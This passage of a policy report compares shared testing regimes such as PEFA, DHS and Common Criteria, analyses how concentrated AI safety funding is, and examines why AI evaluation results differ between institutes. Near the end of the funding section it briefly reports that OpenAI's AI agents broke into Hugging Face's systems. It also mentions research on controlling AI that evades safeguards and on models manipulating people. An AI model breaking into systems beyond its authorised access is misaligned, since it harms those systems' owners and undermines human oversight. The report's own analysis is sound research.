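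In 2001, seven partners set up the Public Expenditure and Financial Accountability programme, or PEFA, to harmonize such assessments. They were the World Bank, the IMF, the European Commission, and the governments of France, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Slovakia and Luxembourg joined in 2019 and the Asian Development Bank in December 2025, according to PEFA. The partners oversee the programme, and the World Bank helps manage it.

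The method, introduced in 2005, scores a country on how closely it follows international good practice in each part of public finance. *Measuring PFM systems*, a guide to the subject, traces it back to the assessments of indebted countries and calls it the "gold standard". Both donors and governments use it. PEFA's summary of an independent evaluation reports that governments use the assessments when planning reforms, and that governments more involved in an assessment also do more to set the reform agenda.

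The same evaluation found that donors were coordinating more of their PEFA assessments, and that no two national assessments overlapped. This is an achievement, but it doesn't show whether donors stopped their other reviews. A donor could take part in a joint PEFA assessment in March and send its own auditors in June, and the evaluators would not have counted this as overlap.

The other reviews seem to have continued. In one country's records, PEFA describes the new assessment as a complement to earlier work there by the World Bank and other donors, including a review of public spending. The World Bank has also kept publishing expenditure reviews, though these cover what a government buys as well as how carefully it handles the money. Donors also missed the Paris target for joint analysis by a wide margin, but that target covered many subjects besides public finance, so the miss is weak evidence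 about PEFA.

Donors may have good reasons to do their own review after a PEFA assessment. A PEFA score describes how well a country's whole public finance system works, whereas a donor about to pay €50 million into the budget wants to know what could happen to its own money. Its parliament may also require a separate check. But some of the work falls on the finance ministry, whose staff have to find the documents and answer the same questions again. PEFA has probably kept donors from inventing several rival scoring systems, but it is still unclear whether it has reduced the number of reviews a finance ministry faces.

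### A survey with one main funder

The Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) have been a shared source of data for even longer. For 40 years, interviewers in poorer countries have asked households similar questions about births, deaths and health, so each country can compare its answers with its neighbours' and with its own from earlier years. bne IntelliNews' *USAID funding cuts have disrupted crucial Demographic and Health Surveys* (2025) reports that the surveys have covered more than 90 countries.

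No treaty obliges governments or donors to accept the results of the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS). They use the results because they trust them and often have nothing better. UNICEF runs a similar series of household surveys, but in some countries the DHS is the only survey that represents the whole population. In Devex's *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut*, an adviser at ICF, the American company that runs the programme, says people see the data as "close to the truth as we can get with statistics". ICF has an interest in that reputation, but the alarm when the surveys stopped suggests that many users agree.

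The surveys relied mainly on USAID, the American aid agency. In February 2025, the US government ended its support and cancelled a contract worth $236.8 million that was meant to run from 2024 to 2029. More than two dozen surveys were under way at the time.

In July 2025, the Gates Foundation gave The DHS Program an emergency grant of $39 million over three years, which made the foundation the programme's largest donor, according to Devex. The grant pays for the website, free access to the data and the completion of some surveys. The programme says other donors and several host countries are paying to finish particular surveys, but some of its services have not resumed.

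The American contract was worth about $47 million a year, and the Gates grant is worth $13 million, a little over a quarter as much. The comparison is rough because host countries and other donors also contribute. PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* fits this picture, reporting from a meeting of experts in May 2026 that the programme had survived but still had gaps in its funding.

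Later surveys can recover some of the missing information by asking women about children born in earlier years, but they can't measure how many children were underweight in 2025. A country that was due for a survey that year may have a permanent gap in its records.

This case shows that a shared test does not necessarily have shared funding. Dozens of governments relied on the surveys, but one of them paid most of the bill, and the programme was at risk when that money stopped. If ten funders had each paid a tenth, the programme could have managed the loss of one. But each would probably have wanted its own questions in the survey, and if the questionnaire kept changing to satisfy them, the results would soon stop being comparable. The Gates Foundation's grant kept the programme running but left it dependent on a single large donor again.

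### Common Criteria and national security

Governments have been much more reluctant to rely on each other's tests of whether computer products resist attack. The Common Criteria, an international standard for such tests, is therefore the closest match to AI evaluations that touch on national security.

A company that wants a certificate pays an approved laboratory to test its product. A national certification body checks the laboratory's work and issues the certificate, which other members of the arrangement recognize. The standard has seven assurance levels, from EAL 1 to EAL 7. At higher levels, evaluators examine the design more closely and try harder to break in.

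The first worldwide arrangement, from 2000, recognized certificates up to EAL 4. The version that replaced it in September 2014 generally recognizes them only up to EAL 2, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a guide from BSI, the German cybersecurity agency. Members also recognize certificates that follow a "collaborative protection profile", a set of security requirements they have developed together for one type of product, such as disk encryption.

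Common Criteria's *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012) explains the reasoning behind the change. All the members agreed that the new profiles would help produce "repeatable, comparable, effective evaluation results", which implies they were dissatisfied with how comparable the results had been. Two countries objected to the lower limit for products without a profile, but it was adopted.

The members had therefore promised to accept each other's results before they had enough evidence that the results were comparable. They later narrowed the promise, which was probably wise. Any competent laboratory can repeat the steps of a simple test, but the result of a demanding one depends on how skilled the people attacking the product are and which tricks they know. Two good laboratories may reach different answers, and neither can easily show that the other missed something.

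A smaller group of European governments has gone further under a separate agreement, SOG-IS, by recognizing more demanding tests on certain products, such as smart cards. The agreement aims to hold evaluations to "high and consistent" standards (SOG-IS, 2010). A small group of agencies that meet regularly can judge each other's competence more easily than a worldwide group can.

Under an earlier version of the agreement (SOG-IS, 1999), even these close partners did not have to recognize a certificate if they were considering the product for protecting classified information. The exception applied only to that use, so a defence ministry could insist on its own tests for a device that would guard military plans, while the same country's tax office relied on a foreign certificate for the same device.

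The worldwide Common Criteria arrangement has a similar exception, and its wording is generally weaker. One version says that each member "should recognise" the others' certificates, whereas the OECD's Decision on chemicals uses "shall".

Governments may be this cautious because a foreign laboratory could miss a weakness, or find one and tell only its own government. They may also know of attack methods that they don't want to reveal by including them in a shared test. The agreements don't state these reasons, but any of them would justify a second, private test.

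Like the chemical system, the arrangement lets countries join on unequal terms. Some members issue certificates, while others only recognize them. Cyprus joined the second group in August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. Joining only to recognize certificates is an inexpensive way for a small country to benefit from tests it couldn't run itself.

### Who gains when others accept the result

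| | Chemical data | PEFA | DHS | Common Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who mainly pays for testing | Companies | Donors and governments | The United States until 2025, now several funders | Companies |
| Who checks quality | National inspectors, whom foreign inspectors evaluate | PEFA's secretariat and outside reviewers | ICF and national statistics offices | National certification bodies |
| How fast the thing tested changes | Hardly at all | Over years | Over years | With each new version |
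| Must others accept the result? | Yes, but they can interpret it themselves | No | No | Within limits, with an exception for classified uses |

The only cases in which members took on a duty to accept results are those where companies pay for the tests. This makes sense because a company facing a second bill of several million euros will complain to its government, which has exporters to protect. A finance ministry that has to answer the same questions for a fourth donor has much less influence. Donors had little selfish reason to harmonize their missions, and have as little reason now to give up their own reviews.

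However, pressure from companies is not enough. Makers of computer products would also like to pay for only one test, but the members of the arrangement covering those products still narrowed its scope. The chemical regulators could promise more because inspectors can trace how a laboratory got its result, and because a mistake about one pesticide rarely gives another country a military advantage. With only four cases, it is hard to tell which of these two reasons mattered more.

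A duty to accept others' test results is also worth less when the tested product changes quickly. A pesticide is the same molecule ten years later, so regulators can keep using a good study of it. A security certificate covers one version of a product, and the company may have released a new version before a foreign buyer reads the certificate. AI models change at least as quickly, and their evaluators have not yet agreed on what makes two results comparable.

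In such fields, countries may gain more from recognizing each other's laboratories than from recognizing individual results. The OECD has revised its rules for running a laboratory only once since 1981, although the tests have changed almost every year. An inspector's finding that a laboratory keeps honest records and has independent quality checks will still be useful when the next product arrives.

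## Is money for AI safety too scattered or too concentrated?

Philanthropic money for AI safety is concentrated. In 2025 one funder, Coefficient Giving, supplied roughly 70% of it. Its share is falling because other funders are growing quickly, but much of the new money comes from people and foundations whose wealth depends on a few AI companies. For many nonprofits in the field, losing their main funder is probably a bigger danger than having to satisfy too many.

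### Who pays, and how much

Nobody publishes official statistics on AI safety funding, so any total has to combine announcements, plans and estimates. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* reports that donors gave about $9 million in 2017. Coefficient alone gave more than $400 million in 2025 and plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, discloses that its main funder is Coefficient.

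The table also includes rough public estimates for other philanthropies. The 2026 estimates date from the middle of that year, and some are little more than guesses.

| Funder | 2025, $ million | 2026, $ million | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 | Published AI safety grants, then planned spending |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | Its own funds and grants by donors it advises; 2026 extrapolated from the first half |
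| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 | Grants by one donor, Jaan Tallinn; 2026 is the middle of a planned range |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 | All planned giving for 2026, perhaps including other causes |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | A guess at the AI safety part of a planned $1 billion |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Its AI safety research programme |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 10 | 10 | The yearly average of money raised over three years |
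| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 | Expected grants through a new joint platform |
| Manifund, Long-Term Future Fund and BlueDot Impact | 9 | 13 | Mostly small grants |
| Total | 554 | 1,793 | |

The rows overlap a little because some of these funders give money to or through each other. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) provides a rough check on the total. It estimates that climate philanthropy, at $9–15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety in 2024, so the 2025 total of $554 million is plausible but may miss some donors.

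Governments spend less. According to DSIT (2025), the British science department, the UK AI Security Institute has a budget of £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) adds £120 million, which would raise the budget to £90 million a year if spread evenly over those four years.

The American institute, CAISI, is much smaller. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts its funding at $11 million and reports a request for $28 million for fiscal year 2027. IFP, an American think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million and estimates that it needs at least $84 million a year to do all the work the government's AI Action Plan assigns it in this area.

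Company money is the hardest to count. AI companies generally don't publish what they spend on their own safety research, and they often support outsiders with credits for free use of their models or software. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), for example, offers researchers up to $50,000 in credits. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in credits to a new British laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and the government is paying £100 million. The two sums aren't directly comparable, because credits can't pay salaries and probably cost a company less to provide than their list price.

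The largest sums have yet to arrive. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the IPO price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, or about $75 billion, into a public benefit fund. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) values the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI at about $130 billion.

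Only a small part of this may go to AI safety. Anthropic has said that its safety research will continue inside the company and that the new fund will make other kinds of giving possible. Many of its employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. But Pollard cites an estimate that AI wealth could add at least $37 billion a year to philanthropy. One percent of that would be $370 million, almost as much as Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025.

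### What the fragmentation index shows

The index is one minus the sum of the squared shares. In 2025 Coefficient had 72.2% of the philanthropic total, Longview 10.8%, the Survival and Flourishing Fund 6.3% and Macroscopic 5.4%. The squares of the remaining shares add up to less than 0.001.

F = 1 − (0.722² + 0.108² + 0.063² + 0.054² + …) = 1 − 0.541 = 0.46

To include governments, the British budget has to be converted to dollars. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts £120 million to $161 million, and at that rate the £66 million budget is about $89 million. Adding the British budget and CAISI's $11 million brings the total to $654 million and the index to 0.59.

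| What is counted | Total, $ million | Coefficient's share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy, 2025 | 554 | 72% | 0.46 |
| Philanthropy and two institutes, 2025 | 654 | 61% | 0.59 |
| Philanthropy, 2026 (expected) | 1,793 | 56% | 0.63 |
| Philanthropy and two institutes, 2026 (expected) | 1,885 | 53% | 0.66 |

The philanthropic index for 2025 is sensitive to gaps in the data. If Coefficient made $100 million of grants that it didn't publish, the index would fall to 0.40. If the list misses $200 million from many small donors, the index would rise to 0.71. Coefficient would still supply more than half the money in both cases.

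Adding governments raises the index because the British institute becomes the second-largest source of money. But an institute's budget mostly pays for its own staff and computing, so a nonprofit that needs a grant can't apply for most of it. The figure without governments, 0.46, is therefore more useful to that nonprofit, while the higher figure is more useful to someone asking whether all AI safety work would stop if one funder stopped giving.

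The index also counts each row as one decision-maker, which is only partly true. Longview moves money for many donors, who can ignore its advice. Coefficient advises more than 20 donors whose money it doesn't control. If those donors mostly follow its recommendations, the field has fewer decision-makers than donors.

### What can go wrong with one main funder

To replace Coefficient's money in 2025, the other philanthropies would have had to give 3.6 times as much as they did. Few of them could have taken over as the main funder of a large grantee. An adviser to wealthy donors recalls strategy meetings in which charities asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. This is only an anecdote, but charities have an obvious reason to ask if their survival depends on one programme officer.

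The field has already lost one large funder. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, so did its foundation, which had supplied a fairly small part of the field's money.

A main funder can also make a mistake that nobody else has the money to correct. Coefficient acknowledges that it was slow to increase its support for technical safety research as AI advanced, and says it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already paying for some of it. Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Coefficient, wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had held back this work, though the team had also found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund.

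Some funding gaps come from a donor's preferences. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, which declines some grants that Coefficient considers outstanding. Coefficient gives the example of conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy.

Coefficient says it can typically point outside donors to grants that are two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spends on AI safety. It published this estimate while trying to recruit donors, so some caution is sensible. If the estimate is right, though, it is strong evidence that concentration does harm, because very good projects go unfunded when one foundation doesn't want to pay for them or shouldn't pay for more of them.

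### Would two Coefficient Givings be better than one twice as big?

The adviser who recalled those meetings has argued that they would. With the expected figures for 2026, doubling Coefficient's budget would lower the philanthropic index to 0.46, while adding a second funder of the same size would raise it to 0.72. The total would be the same. (The adviser runs a small fund, which could gain if donors spread their money more widely.)

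Much of the case depends on funders' errors of judgement. Suppose each funder independently turns down 30% of good projects and accepts 10% of harmful ones, and a project goes ahead if at least one funder accepts it.

| Independent funders | Good projects that nobody funds | Harmful projects that someone funds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 9% | 19% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 41% |

A second funder funds most of the good projects that the first one missed, but nearly doubles the number of harmful projects that go ahead. Philosophers call the second effect the unilateralist's curse. It matters in AI safety because a project can do real damage, for example by publishing research that helps people misuse AI. Funders can reduce the problem by telling each other why they turned a project down, whereas a single funder has no other funder to point out its mistakes.

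Real funders are less independent of one another than assumed in the table. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world do this work. A new foundation would probably hire some of them, and they would bring their opinions with them. Their departure might also weaken the funder they left.

The shortage of grantmakers is nevertheless a reason to want more organizations. If 60 people distributed the $1.8 billion expected for 2026, each would have to handle about $30 million. A manager at Coefficient told 80,000 Hours that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves money unspent for another year. Few organizations can double their staff every year without lowering their standards, so several organizations growing at once may put the money to use sooner. They can also specialize, which may help because a team that spends months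 investigating a $100 million grant may be poorly suited to assessing a $100,000 request.

### The case for a dominant funder

The aid research suggested that lacking a lead donor does more harm than having many donors. By that standard, AI safety is fairly well placed, because Coefficient is large enough to bear much of the loss when the field has gaps or donors pay for the same thing twice.

It does much of what a good lead donor would do. It offers other donors lists of grants suited to their interests, helps them assess proposals and refers them to funds it doesn't run. In 2026 it began looking for people to found new organizations, through a programme called *Project Tailwind*. A funder with 2% of the money would find it hard to justify the staff for all this.

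Coefficient has had some clear successes. It supported Cybench, a set of hacking tests that developers and institutes use before AI models are released, and early work by the nonprofit Redwood Research on keeping AI systems under control even if they try to evade safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute now does similar work. Coefficient chose these examples itself, so we can't use them to judge how often its grants fail. But they show that a funder with a long-term interest in a field can pay for tools that others then use. CGIAR's gene banks were a similar shared resource, and its donors neglected them.

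Coefficient has also tried to make grantees less dependent on it. Many of its leading grantees want less than half of their money to come from any one source, which makes outside gifts more valuable. If a group won't let Good Ventures supply more than a share L of its budget, each dollar from other donors allows Good Ventures to add L/(1 − L) dollars. That is $1 if the limit is 50% and about 67 cents if it is 40%.

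Limiting one funder's share of a group's budget also makes losses larger when other donors leave. Suppose a group receives $1 million from Good Ventures and $1 million from others, and limits Good Ventures to half of its funding. If another donor withdraws $300,000, the group has to give up $300,000 from Good Ventures as well or break its rule. Such a limit protects well against the funder's influence, but it does little for financial stability unless the group has several other donors.

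### How funders work together

The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems act as people intend. *The Alignment Project* lists 16 backers, including government bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia, philanthropies, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The fund's first round awarded more than £27 million to about 60 projects, an average of roughly £450,000. Researchers could also get computing power, advice from the institute's staff and, in some cases, private investment.

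One application therefore gave a researcher access to money from many sources. It is too early to judge the research, and the fund may not last. In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (February 2026), the UK government promised a second round that summer. According to the project's website, applications are now closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. CGIAR's experience suggests that a pool needs commitments lasting several years, and a researcher who wants to hire a team would also have good reason to want multi-year funding.

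Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI started the AI Safety Fund in 2023 through their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, together with several philanthropic donors. It opened with a little over $10 million for independent research, including better ways of testing models. That is less than 2% of what philanthropies gave in 2025, so the fund could help particular researchers but hardly changes who pays for the field.

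The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a more unusual method called the S-Process. Each evaluator estimates how useful each additional dollar would be to each applicant. The first $100,000 might allow a small group to survive, while the fifth $100,000 might only pay for a nicer office. The funder makes similar estimates of how much to trust each evaluator. Software uses these estimates to simulate different ways of dividing the money. People then discuss the results and revise their estimates, and the funder can make final changes.

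Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* recommended $34.33 million in grants, up from $19.86 million in the 2024 round. Earlier rounds included several funders, but in 2025 the money came from one person, the programmer Jaan Tallinn, advised by twelve evaluators.

The evaluators worked in three groups, whose recommendations could differ widely. For the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organizations, the main group recommended $46,000 and a group with a special interest in freedom recommended $1,561,000. Some of the gap may come from the groups' different instructions or from how the software divides the cost. Even so, it suggests that a grantee's funding can depend heavily on who reads its application, which is a good reason to have more than one reader.

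About 28% of the money was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors give too. The fund recommended $548,000 for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, but $428,000 of that was a matching pledge. Such pledges give grantees a strong reason to find new donors, but also mean more fundraising and a less certain budget.

Lightcone Commons is a platform that offers a similar process to any number of funders. When two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to what each is giving away in that round. If one is giving $9 million and the other $1 million, they would pay $450,000 and $50,000 towards a $500,000 project. This is meant to stop funders from waiting in the hope that someone else will pay. Funders can see applications and nearly all evaluations before they commit money, and they pay a 5% fee on the grants they make.

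Lightcone Commons has completed its first funding round. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, one of the platform's evaluators expected the round to involve about $20 million. Early backers include Tallinn and Moskovitz, so the platform is partly coordinating money that was already in the field. Funders can leave at any time, which makes it easy for them to join but gives grantees no assurance of funding next year.

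**Advisers and joint calls.** Coefficient usually advises donors on their separate giving instead of pooling their money. It argues that the source of a grant affects how people receive policy work. For example, a group trying to influence European law benefits from having recognizably European funders. This seems right, and vaccine funds differ in this respect, since a vaccine works equally well whoever paid for it.

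Two funders can also share an application form. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a joint call with Macroscopic Ventures, offered about $10 million in October 2026. The first application was supposed to take under an hour, and a final decision was due within eight weeks.

Coordination among grantees has received less money. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that when Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model, dozens of organizations each worked out their own response, duplicating effort and contradicting one another in public. Founders Pledge gave $301,600 to Future Matters, a nonprofit that runs coordination groups for about 130 organizations. This account is the funder's explanation of its own grant, and it includes no estimate of how much work was wasted.

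### What separate funders cost grantees

The evidence that AI safety grantees suffer from too much paperwork is mostly anecdotal. Lightcone Commons claims that an average charitable application takes more than six months and that applicants often have to approach dozens of funders, rewriting their proposal for each. But this claim is about charity in general, and Lightcone Commons is selling a solution to the problem it describes. A good study would survey grantees on how many applications and reports they wrote last year and how many days these took.

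Grant sizes give a rough idea of where the burden of applying might fall. In 2025 Coefficient published 226 AI safety grants, averaging about $1.8 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's averaged about $390,000. Manifund, a platform for quick, public grants, made 234, averaging roughly $26,000. An organization that needs $2 million a year would need about one average grant from Coefficient, five from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, or 77 from Manifund. Few organizations would try to raise that much through Manifund, and small grants are useful to individuals, such as a student who needs three months' rent. But a growing nonprofit that wants to depend less on Coefficient will probably have to write several more applications for the same money.

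Restricted money seems to be a smaller problem in AI safety than in aid, at least with some funders. Nearly all the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations for 2025 are for "general support" of an organization or one of its programmes, so the recipient can decide whether to spend the money on researchers or rent. Other funders pay for specific tasks. Founders Pledge, for example, gave Apart Research $200,000 towards a six-month project to test whether AI models manipulate people. The European Union's AI Office needed the work before its new powers took effect in August, so a short, restricted grant suited the project. But an evaluator with only grants like this would struggle to keep its staff between projects.

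Delay may do more harm than paperwork. A grantmaker at Coefficient told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who were leaving a major AI company and had other job offers. Coefficient funded them to start an organization, which she thought probably wouldn't have happened if it had moved more slowly. This is only one story, but it fits what several funders have said about their lack of staff. The Survival and Flourishing Fund deals with delay by paying some applicants in advance, and it had already paid out more than $6 million by the time it announced its 2025 recommendations.

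### Funders whose money could disappear together

Having more funders protects grantees less when the funders hold similar investments. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that money for independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on how much those companies are worth. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz, like the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's staff, have much of their wealth tied to AI.

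Chen asked a few people in the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One passed on an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's Claude model but would have guessed higher. These answers are a very weak basis for a forecast, but the consequences of such a loss are easier to work out. The OpenAI Foundation's stake would fall from $130 billion to $26 billion, still about 100 times what it is expected to spend on AI safety in 2026, so it could continue that spending if it wanted to. An employee who had promised to donate a few million dollars' worth of shares might have far less to give.

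Government money would offer some protection, since a fall in AI shares wouldn't directly reduce an institute's budget, although politics could. In mid-2026 Founders Pledge warned that support for the British institute had weakened and paid for a campaign to defend it. A few months later the government announced the extra £120 million. The warning may have been too pessimistic, or the campaign may have helped.

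### When companies pay the people who test them

An evaluator that depends on an AI company for money has a reason to avoid upsetting it. This is a different problem from fragmentation, and adding funders doesn't solve it if they are all AI companies. Ten companies could each pay a tenth of an evaluator's budget, which gives a fragmentation index of 0.90, and all ten might still prefer lenient tests.

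A test can be useful even when a company pays for it. Regulators accept the safety tests that pesticide companies pay for, because government inspectors check the laboratories. AI evaluators have no established inspection system like that, so who pays them matters more.

One safeguard is to let someone other than the donor choose the recipients. OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the total. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*, OpenAI said that its contribution wouldn't influence which projects were chosen, and the UK AI Security Institute oversees the selection. This prevents a company from rewarding a friendly researcher directly. But OpenAI can still decide whether to contribute again, and an institute that wants another gift might hesitate to fund work that would embarrass the company. There is no public evidence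 that this has happened. A multi-year commitment that the company couldn't withdraw would remove much of the temptation.

Credits create a more practical dependence, because a researcher who relies on a company's free credits to test its models may be unable to repeat the test if the company stops providing them. The British biosecurity laboratory will study biological threats and isn't meant to judge AI companies, but the government will accept up to £200 million in credits from two companies whose models another government body tests.

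Foundations that own shares in AI companies are harder to classify. The OpenAI Foundation is a charity, but it also appoints OpenAI's board. If an evaluator's findings reduced OpenAI's value by 1%, the foundation would lose about $1.3 billion on paper, roughly five times its expected AI safety spending for 2026. It may well still want honest tests, since a serious accident could cost it much more. Even so, an evaluator of OpenAI's models would be wise not to rely on the foundation for most of its budget.

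After OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help investigate. Stan reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient, so it didn't need OpenAI's money to survive and could risk displeasing it. But that freedom came from a single large funder, and Redwood would be in a much weaker position if Coefficient stopped funding it.

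## Do AI evaluators repeat each other's work or produce results that cannot be compared?

Incomparable results are a better-documented problem in AI evaluation than wasteful repetition. Even an evaluator with secure funding and no ties to the companies it tests can produce scores that cannot be compared with anyone else's. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) found that separate parties rarely publish results for the same model on the same test. When different organizations did report the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% about half the time. Members of the Network have run tests together since 2024, and much of what they learned was about why their results differed.

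### Why competent teams score the same model differently

Researchers have published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 for the model LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap to differences in the evaluation frameworks the teams used. A gap of 15 points is large enough to change which of two models looks better.

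Frameworks and teams differ in details that are easy to overlook. Teams may differ in whether they show the model several solved examples before each question and whether they tell it to reason step by step before answering. Teams testing an agent, an AI system that uses tools and takes many steps on its own, also decide which tools it gets and how long it may work.

The number of attempts can affect a score more than any of these. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each task on a single attempt, and its attempts are independent. The chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the model solves about 89% of the tasks at least once. Two teams could therefore accurately report scores of 20% and 89% for the same model if one allowed a single attempt per task and the other allowed ten.

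That calculation assumes all the tasks are equally difficult. If they aren't, the same average success rate can lead to very different results over ten attempts.

| Chance of solving each task on one attempt | Average over single attempts | Solved at least once in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 20% on every task | 20% | 89% |
| 40% on half the tasks, 0% on the rest | 20% | 50% |
| 100% on a fifth of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 20% | 20% |

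A reader therefore can't convert one kind of score into the other without results for each task. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives these results for two models that each attempted 79 hacking exercises ten times. One model solved 45 of the exercises (57%) on some attempts but not on others, and the other model had mixed results on 39 (49%). All of these exercises would count as solved if a team required only one success, and none would count if it required ten out of ten, so the choice of rule alone would change the models' scores by 57 and 49 percentage points.

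The right rule depends on the purpose of the test. The more generous rule suits a test for dangerous abilities, because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. But a company that wants an agent to handle its invoices needs it to succeed nearly every time. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues for measuring reliability as well as accuracy.

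Results can also differ because of how teams score answers. A program that looks for "42" may reject "forty-two", and it will find nothing if the model reaches its length limit before giving an answer. When an AI model judges open-ended answers, its verdict can depend on the instructions the team gives it.

Two teams can also use the same setting and still not test under the same conditions. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. In the hacking exercises, one model's average score fell by about 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, while the other was much less sensitive. Seah and colleagues think the reason lies in two further settings, which kept the second model to its more likely words at every temperature but left the first unrestricted. (A shorter account, UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, names the opposite model as the sensitive one,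 probably by mistake.)

Finally, the teams may not be testing exactly the same model. In a report, "GPT-4" may refer to any of several versions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* guidance warns that companies hosting the same model can offer it with materially different abilities. For example, a company may store the model's internal numbers less precisely to save memory, or limit how much text the model can read at once.

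### What the institutes learned by testing together

Members of the Network have published three joint exercises. These were mainly meant to improve methods, so the scores provide little evidence about which models are safe.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the tests | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore and the United Kingdom, with repeats by Australia and Japan | Singapore, the United Kingdom, the EU and Australia, with variations by France and South Korea |
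| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Several, not named |
| Languages | 14, in one of three tests | 10 | 9 |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading, general knowledge | Harmful requests, hacking | Data leaks, fraud, hacking |

The first exercise was the closest to a true repeat, because three institutes gave the same model the same tests. One test was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three institutes showed the model eight solved examples and asked it to reason step by step, and two used the same examples. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reports that the model scored 89.9% in Singapore's run, 94.8% in Britain's and 96.4% in America's. Its error rate was therefore nearly three times as high in Singapore's run as in America's.

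The institutes then shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the differences to how their programs extracted answers and to limits on the length of the model's reasoning. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%. The original score was believable, so Singapore would have had little reason to suspect a problem without the other two results.

On SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage, the teams wrote different prompts on purpose. They measured F1, which combines how many of a model's answers are right with how many of the right answers it finds. The British team gave basic instructions without examples and got 73.3. The Singaporean team added four examples and got 77.5. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent more time improving its instructions, and got 82.7. The American score is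 closer to what the model can do with expert help, while the British score may be closer to what an ordinary user would see.

For the second exercise, the institutes agreed on the prompts for the hacking tests before starting. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this saved time they might otherwise have spent reconciling results. The institutes also divided the work. Britain ran the hacking tests, and Singapore ran the tests of harmful requests in all ten languages. The other institutes checked the answers in languages their staff knew well.

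Dividing the work avoids most disagreements between teams but removes the check that had exposed Singapore's error. If one institute runs every test and its code contains a mistake, the mistake affects every language. Australia and Japan reduced this risk somewhat by repeating the Mandarin and Japanese tests on their own systems.

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts of human checkers with those of an AI judge. They disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Most often, the model had begun with a warning and then given harmful information anyway, and the judge had passed the answer because of the warning. An institute that relied on the judge alone would have rated the models safer than its own staff did.

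Translation caused problems that no common setting could have solved. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help break copyright by asking it for help misusing T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The Canadian reviewers pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was harmless there. A score for "violations of intellectual property" can therefore depend on which country's law the checker applies.

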